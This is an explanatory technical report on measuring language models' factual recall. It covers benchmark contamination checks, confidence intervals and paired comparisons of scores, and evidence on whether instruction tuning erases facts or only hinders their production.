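In mathematics, an evaluator can change the numbers in a question to check whether a model has learned the method or only memorised the answer. Factual recall has no equivalent check, because a model that learned from an encyclopedia that Turbo was founded in 1840 gives the same answer as one that learned it from SimpleQA's answer key.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, which a model can use in many contexts, from memory of a particular text. A model can gain either from training on a benchmark question. If it has read SimpleQA's question about Turbo and can give the year however the question is worded, it knows the fact.

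The score is still misleading because the test questions are a sample, meant to estimate how many obscure facts a model has learned in general. A model that has trained on those questions knows a larger share of their answers than of comparable facts that aren't in a benchmark.

Some signs of contamination also become uninformative when the task is recall. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a contaminated model's sampled solutions to leaked mathematics problems stay close to its greedy solution, whereas its solutions to other problems vary. Their correction lowers the probability of the next token whenever a sample starts to follow the greedy solution. In a recall test, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked about a fact it knows well, so this correction would suppress genuine knowledge as well as leaked answers.

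#### Paraphrased questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite MMLU questions in two ways. One version used entirely different wording, and the other described people or things indirectly without naming them. The idea is that a model that relies on memorised wording should do worse on the new versions. For the question about Sugeno, the rewrites might look like this:

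| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
| Paraphrased | Which person was the 2010 winner of the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award? |
| Indirect | Who won the 2010 IEEE award named after the inventor of the perceptron? |

The indirect version needs a second fact, that Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, so a model may score lower on such questions only because they are harder. The plain paraphrase is a fairer test, but base models are sensitive to wording even without contamination. A drop in score is therefore evidence of contamination only if it is clearly larger than the drop for a model that can't have seen the benchmark.

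An unchanged score doesn't rule out contamination either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "soft contamination" for training data that contains the meaning of a test question in other words. A model trained on several versions of a question can probably answer another. For factual recall, the boundary of soft contamination is also hard to draw, since an encyclopedia sentence that states the answer means much the same as the question and answer together.

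#### New questions from the same pages

An evaluator can follow a SimpleQA question's source link and write a second question about another fact on the same page. If the two facts are equally obscure, a model trained on the page but not on the benchmark should do about equally well on both questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that new questions are less vulnerable to contamination, even if the source material was in the training data.

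The hard part is making the new questions as difficult as the old ones. New questions that haven't passed SimpleQA's difficulty filter will tend to be easier, which would hide contamination. Testing a second model whose training data predates SimpleQA helps to correct for this:

excess gap = (old − new) for the tested model − (old − new) for the older model

Suppose the tested model scores 45% on the old questions and 38% on the new ones, while the older model scores 20% and 22%. The tested model's gap is 7 points and the older model's is −2, so the excess gap is 9 points. If possible, the older model should be about as strong as the tested one, because a much weaker model may fail nearly all the questions in both sets, and its scores would then reveal little about their difficulty.

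#### A matched set that stays private

FACTS Parametric has a public and a private half. If the halves are equally hard, a model that scores much higher on the public half was probably trained on it. Only Kaggle, which holds the private half, can make this comparison.

Hou and colleagues point out that rebuilding a benchmark is expensive and that the new questions can leak as soon as someone releases them. Keeping half of the questions private avoids this problem. It doesn't help if contamination affects both halves equally, for example if a developer generated training questions from the Wikipedia pages used for both. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, but the model's score would overstate how much it recalls from pages that the benchmark doesn't cover.

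### SimpleQA

SimpleQA's questions and answers have been on the open web since 2024. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) warns that AI agents with a search tool may find them together, for example on Hugging Face, while being tested on them. A base model tested on recall can't search, but the crawlers that collect pre-training text may find the same pages, so any base model whose training data includes web pages from after SimpleQA's release could have been trained on the answers. Epoch AI does protect its logs, which show the SimpleQA Verified questions with models' answers, from automated access.

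Neither *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* nor Zawalski and colleagues tested SimpleQA, but if a model reliably repeats the answers it has memorised, its published score is an upper limit on the share it has memorised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash can therefore have memorised at most 30.1% of SimpleQA Verified, and the small models that scored below 7% have clearly not memorised the set. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the limit is 55.2%, which is much less reassuring. But V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by 28.7 points on FACTS Parametric, slightly more than its 25.1-point lead on SimpleQA Verified. Contamination of SimpleQA alone would not produce a similar lead on a set that other people wrote.

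An evaluator with access to a base model can run the continuation test on SimpleQA directly. A thousand prompts with 1,024 tokens of output each come to about a million tokens, which is cheap. The demonstrations can come from the SimpleQA file, in their original order, because this test checks whether the model can reproduce the file, not how well it recalls facts. Matches within a cluster of similar questions should not count. A model that sees a question about the founding of Motavita could write the one about Turbo without having memorized it, and could know the year from another source, much as it can complete a WinoGrande pair.

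Output that reproduces errors or distinctive wording from an answer key would be much stronger evidence of contamination. A model that repeatedly gives the wrong answers that Haas and colleagues corrected may have learned them from the old key, but the evaluator has to check that the same errors don't also appear on ordinary web pages. If a base model writes "acceptable range: anything between" after a number, as the SimpleQA Verified key does, and no demonstration contains that phrase, the model has almost certainly trained on that key.

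## Reading the score

If a base model gets 300 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified right, its score is 30.0%. The decimal is misleading, because another thousand questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result.

### How far chance can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar ones. When every answer is either right or wrong, a score of p on N questions has a standard error of

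√(p(1 − p) / N)

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Over many such tests, about 95% of these intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole supply of questions. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Score | SimpleQA (4,326 questions) | SimpleQA Verified (1,000) | A 100-question subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
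| 30% | 0.70 | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 1.58 | 5.0 |

A score of 30% on SimpleQA Verified therefore has an interval from 27.2% to 32.8%. On the 100-question subset, the same score has an interval from 21% to 39%.

With greedy decoding, a second run gives the same score, which can make the result look more certain than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Greedy decoding removes prediction noise, but rerunning the same questions can't reveal data noise.

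Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score. A recall test uses greedy decoding for a different reason, to measure the model's first choice.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of the full SimpleQA. Suppose a model scores 30% overall but misses all 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. With Miller's correction for clusters of related questions, that group alone raises the standard error from 0.70 to 1.08 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, he found the correction tripled the standard error. SimpleQA Verified has few related questions left, so the simple formula should be nearly accurate.

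### The spread from redrawing the demonstrations

Five other demonstrations might have produced a different score on the same questions. Repeating the test with several sets is a direct way to check. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) did this on TriviaQA with UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. It reported the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds, each used to draw and shuffle five examples, and the standard deviation was small. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used the same ten sets of demonstrations for every target question in a task. It sampled one answer per question and set, so its standard deviations also include decoding noise, which greedy decoding would have avoided.

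Let τ be the standard deviation of a model's long-run accuracy from one set of demonstrations to another. The observed standard deviation s is somewhat larger than τ, since individual questions also flip between right and wrong by chance. If two sets lead to different results on a share d of the questions, then

τ² ≈ s² − d / 2N

and the standard error of a score from one randomly drawn set is

√(p(1 − p) / N + τ²)

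The table uses p = 30%, τ = 1 point and d = 10%. The values for τ and d are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for a base model on SimpleQA.

| What the standard error covers | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions only | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Questions and one random set of demonstrations | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| Questions and the average of five sets | 0.77 | 1.38 |

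Averaging over five demonstration sets removes most of the extra error. On SimpleQA Verified, it brings the standard error below the value for questions alone, because random flips between right and wrong answers partly cancel out.

Adding questions reduces only the first term under the root. On the full SimpleQA, the demonstrations would add more uncertainty than the questions, and an evaluator who ignored the demonstrations would report an interval that is much too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in tests that use model graders. In his safety and ideology examples, standard errors were two to three times as large once he accounted for the choice of prompt wording and grader. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, nominal 95% intervals missed the true value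 more often as the data grew. Short factual answers leave a grader less room for judgement, so the correction for a recall test is probably smaller.

### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. Let a be the number that only model A gets right and b the number that only model B gets right. The lead and its standard error are

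D = (a − b) / N

SE(D) = √( ((a + b)/N − D²) / N )

Here is an invented result for two base models on SimpleQA Verified with the same five demonstrations:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 230 | 90 | 320 |
| A wrong | 60 | 620 | 680 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Model A leads by (90 − 60)/1,000, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.22. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the evaluator knew only the two scores and treated them as independent, the standard error would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.06. The interval would then run from −1.0 to 7.0, which includes zero, so the evaluator could not tell which model is better.

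Model A's lead might still be due to this particular prompt. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with four more sets of demonstrations, giving both models the same sets, and the five leads are 3.0, 1.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.7 points. They average 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the choice of sets adds a standard error of 0.67/√5, or 0.30. Combining this with the standard error of 1.22 from the questions gives 1.26, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.2 points. Model A is probably better at recalling facts of this kind, but its advantage could be very small.

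Developers rarely publish results for individual questions, so readers usually can't do this calculation. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Using this as a rule of thumb assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

The rule helps interpret DeepSeek's scores for two of its base models, V3.2 and the newer V4-Flash. The FACTS Parametric row assumes that DeepSeek used the 1,052 public questions.

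| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Flash | Lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 1.8 | 1.45 | −1.0 to 4.6 |
| FACTS Parametric | 27.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 1.46 | 3.9 to 9.7 |

The lead on SimpleQA Verified could easily be chance. We could rule that out only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 85 of the 1,000 questions, and the rule of thumb implies that they disagree on about 210. The lead on FACTS Parametric is too large to be chance, even with the wider unpaired interval. V4-Flash recalls more than V3.2, but the evidence comes from FACTS Parametric.

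### The instruction tax

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is also difficult because the two usually get different prompts, and error bars don't account for that difference. In October 2026, Khalil and Mourad reported a large gap in favour of a base model and called it the "instruction tax". Their overall results come from the LM-KBC challenge, which allowed models of up to 32 billion parameters and no searching or further training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an average per-question F1 score of 0.684 over 475 questions when it completed statements, and the tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat format.

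The tuned model did not lose for lack of effort. Its prompts included a definition of the relation and six solved examples, and the system had the model check each candidate answer separately. It still scored lower on all six relations:

| Relation | Tuned, chat | Base, statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Capacity of a venue | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| Place of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
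| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Neighbouring countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

Some of these gaps could reflect better judgement about when to leave a question blank. This is unlikely to explain the two largest, because questions about areas and capacities always have an answer.

The two overall scores that differ by 0.116 came from different systems as well as different sets of weights. Khalil and Mourad therefore also ran the statement-based system on both versions of four models, refitting its thresholds as needed. The last column below gives the remaining difference in the overall score. The other columns come from their smaller test on the areas of 100 places, in which they sampled each model 8 to 12 times per place. "Most frequent" is the percentage of places for which the most frequent answer was right, and "any sample" is the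 percentage for which at least one sample was right.

| Model | Base, most frequent | Tuned in chat, most frequent | Tuned on statements, most frequent | Base, any sample | Tuned in chat, any sample | Overall gap, same system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 | 95 | 69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 | 84 | 47 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 | 90 | 87 | 0.016 |
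| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 | 0.000 |

For Gemma 3 27B, about three quarters of the overall gap remained with the same system, so the chat format can explain only a small part of it. The system may still favour the base model, since Khalil and Mourad developed it for that model. For Mistral-Nemo and Gemma 2 27B, the gap nearly or completely disappeared. Their 8-point gaps on areas are less than two standard errors by Wang's rule, because 100 places is a small sample. The results are good evidence that tuning reduced recall in the Gemma 3 models, but not that it does so in general.

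Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording on the same 100 places they used to score it. They caution that this makes the scores slightly too high and favours models whose results vary more with the wording, so they recommend using this test only to rank models. The overall scores are more reliable because they come from separate test questions, and the researchers fitted the prompts and thresholds on training data.

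The conclusion that tuning made Gemma 3 27B forget facts rests on the fall in its "any sample" score from 95% to 69%. It treats this score as a ceiling on what a model could get right, but twelve samples are too few to set one. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, all twelve samples will miss it in 54% of cases. Guessing can also inflate the score, because an area counts as right if it is within 5% of the true value. Suppose a model knows only that a lake's area lies between two values, one twice the other, and spreads its guesses evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. Each guess then has about a 14% chance of counting as right, and at least one of twelve will do so about 85% of the time. A base model with more varied guesses could therefore get a higher "any sample" score without knowing more areas.

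Giving both versions the same text, as in the statement-based test, isn't neutral either. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave base and tuned models identical plain-text prompts that put a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, before the question. Tuning lowered the rate at which the Qwen3 models gave the remembered answer by 12.7 percentage points on average, but raised it by 20.9 points for the Ministral 3 Instruct models. The wording mattered even more, as the tuned Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital after "Q: What is the capital of" but gave it 95% of the time after "Of course, the capital of". An ordinary recall test doesn't include a false statement, so the effects there should be much smaller. But if tuning changes how a model responds to a wording, a single shared prompt can favour one version, so testing several wordings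 is safer.

### Kimi K2 on SimpleQA

Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K2 also seem to show a drop in factual recall from instruction tuning. The base model answered 35.3% of SimpleQA correctly with five demonstrations, and the tuned model answered 31.0% correctly. With 4,326 questions, the 4.3-point gap is about four standard errors even without pairing the models' results by question, so the choice of questions doesn't explain it.

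Refusals could explain why the tuned model scored 4.3 points lower. A base model with ordinary demonstrations answers nearly every question, but Moonshot AI reports only the share of correct answers, so readers can't tell how often the tuned model declined. If it declined a quarter of the questions and would have guessed 17% of those correctly, refusals alone would account for the difference.

The prompts probably differed too. The results for the base models specify five demonstrations, but those for the tuned models give no number, so the tuned model may have had no examples of the expected answers. Leaked demonstrations can be ruled out as a cause, since five of them could have added less than 0.1 points.

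In the same tables, the difference runs the other way for DeepSeek-V3. Its base model scored 26.5% and the tuned version from March 2025 scored 27.7%, a gap small enough to be chance. Because refusals and prompts could have affected the two families differently, the contrast with Kimi K2 doesn't show that Moonshot AI's tuning did more damage. A fairer test would give both versions of each model the same demonstrations, tell the tuned version to guess when unsure, and compare the results question by question.

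### Facts that become harder to produce

A tuned model that gives fewer right answers may have lost the facts or only the ability to produce them. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by further training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions whose answers came with explanations. The model's exact-match score on a matched set of TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions barely changed.

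Multiple choice is easier, since a model can rule out options without being able to name the answer. Chen and colleagues ran two further, more convincing checks on 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly after it. In 77.3% of these cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right again. If these cases are typical, real forgetting accounts for at most about a tenth of the lost answers.

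The paper also introduces a training method that keeps the model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to those of the original base model. With this method, medical training lowered the score on the full TriviaQA set from 65.0% to 51.6%, whereas ordinary training lowered it to 44.0%. This result shows that some of the damage can be prevented during training, but not that a model trained in the ordinary way still has the facts.

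Format problems are unlikely to explain most of the gap for Gemma 3 27B, since about three quarters of it remained when the tuned model was also given statements to complete. The model's tuning was also very different from training on a single medical dataset. A more relevant question for Gemma 3 is whether models store answers that they don't give even when the format is clear.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026). They asked 16 tuned models questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, with five demonstrations, and started each reply with the first token of the correct answer. Among questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy.

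The first token also provides information about the answer. Sok and colleagues point out that a model given "P" as the first token of an Olympic host city can guess Paris. They therefore ran a second experiment on four models, using questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. Each model continued once from the correct token and once from a wrong token that fitted the same type of answer and had been about equally probable. A model with no knowledge of the fact should be as confident in its continuation from "L", as in London, as from "P".

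The models were more confident after the correct first token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This matches recognising the correct token in 20% to 33% of cases and guessing at random in the rest. Some of the corrected errors therefore involve stored facts, but "between a fifth and a half" overestimates how many. The models could rarely use this knowledge without help. When Llama 3.1 8B tried many possible first letters, it was usually more confident in its original wrong answer than in the right one.

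In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about people's spouses, record labels, authors and the makers of products. The researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranked higher. The classifier's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the models' output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

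One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list by hand, and the classifier then ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or 7.2% counting only those where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck, since ranking the answers at random would sometimes put the correct one first. But they make up about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. Random ranking would succeed that often only if each question had about five different wrong answers, and 1,000 samples probably produced more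 than that.

This weakens the argument that tuning erased facts from Gemma 3. If a model can fail to produce a stored answer in 1,000 attempts, that answer's absence from a dozen samples is poor evidence of forgetting. But neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Sok and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, so their results don't show that the facts missing from Gemma 3's answers survived tuning. Running the classifier on both versions of Gemma 3 with the same questions would be a more direct test.

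### In what sense the score is a lower bound

If the correct answers come from the model's weights, few-shot accuracy is a lower bound on the share of tested facts the model has stored, because it may have stored other facts that the prompt failed to elicit. Petroni and colleagues made a similar argument for LAMA in 2019.

A short formula shows what this depends on. Let S be the share of facts stored, r the chance that the model produces a stored fact in a form the grader accepts, and g the chance that it gets the answer right without having stored the fact. Then

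score = S × r + (1 − S) × g

The score is below S as long as the model misses more stored facts than it guesses correctly.

For large models, the bound can be far below the true value. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 tuned models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the article up to that point, could usually supply the fact or answer a question about it. To count as known, the model also had to usually answer four separate questions about the fact, two of them reversed. For example, a model might have to name both the club where Oasis first played and the band that first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but a quarter to a third did not count as known when the models answered without reasoning first.

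An article can help a model guess the next fact, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable ones. Their measure of recall is also stricter than a SimpleQA score because a model must answer all four questions. Their comparison of common and rare facts is still informative. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read pages and could recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least-read pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. SimpleQA's questions are mostly about obscure facts, so a large model's score may be especially far below the share of facts it has stored. Small models more often lack the fact altogether, with 85% of the facts missing from Gemma 3 1B and 23% from Gemma 3 27B.

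A lower bound on what each of two models has stored isn't enough to rank them by how much they have stored. For example, Kimi K2's base and tuned versions could contain exactly the same facts and differ only in r.

Guessing matters most when scores are low:

| Hypothetical model | Facts stored (S) | r | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40% | 0.7 | 3% | 29.8% |
| Small | 3% | 0.7 | 3% | 5.0% |

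The small model's score is higher than the share of facts it has stored, so the bound fails. Several published scores of small base models on SimpleQA Verified are in this range. Since r can't exceed one, a corrected bound is

S ≥ (score − g) / (1 − g)

An evaluator can estimate g roughly by grading a model's answers against the answer keys of other questions of the same kind, such as other questions that ask for a year. This counts accidental matches but not educated guesses, as when a model infers a person's birthplace from a Polish surname, so the true g is probably higher.

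Demonstration leakage invalidates the bound more directly, because the model can copy a leaked answer from the prompt without having it in its weights. In the worst case calculated earlier, with all 25 demonstrations leaked, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 30.1% on SimpleQA Verified corresponds to a clean score of 28.3%. The lower end of the 95% interval would then be 25.5%, and an assumed g of 2% would reduce the corrected bound to 24%.

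If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Those answers are still stored in the weights, so the score remains a lower bound on the model's recall of the facts tested, but not on its recall of equally obscure facts that aren't in any benchmark.
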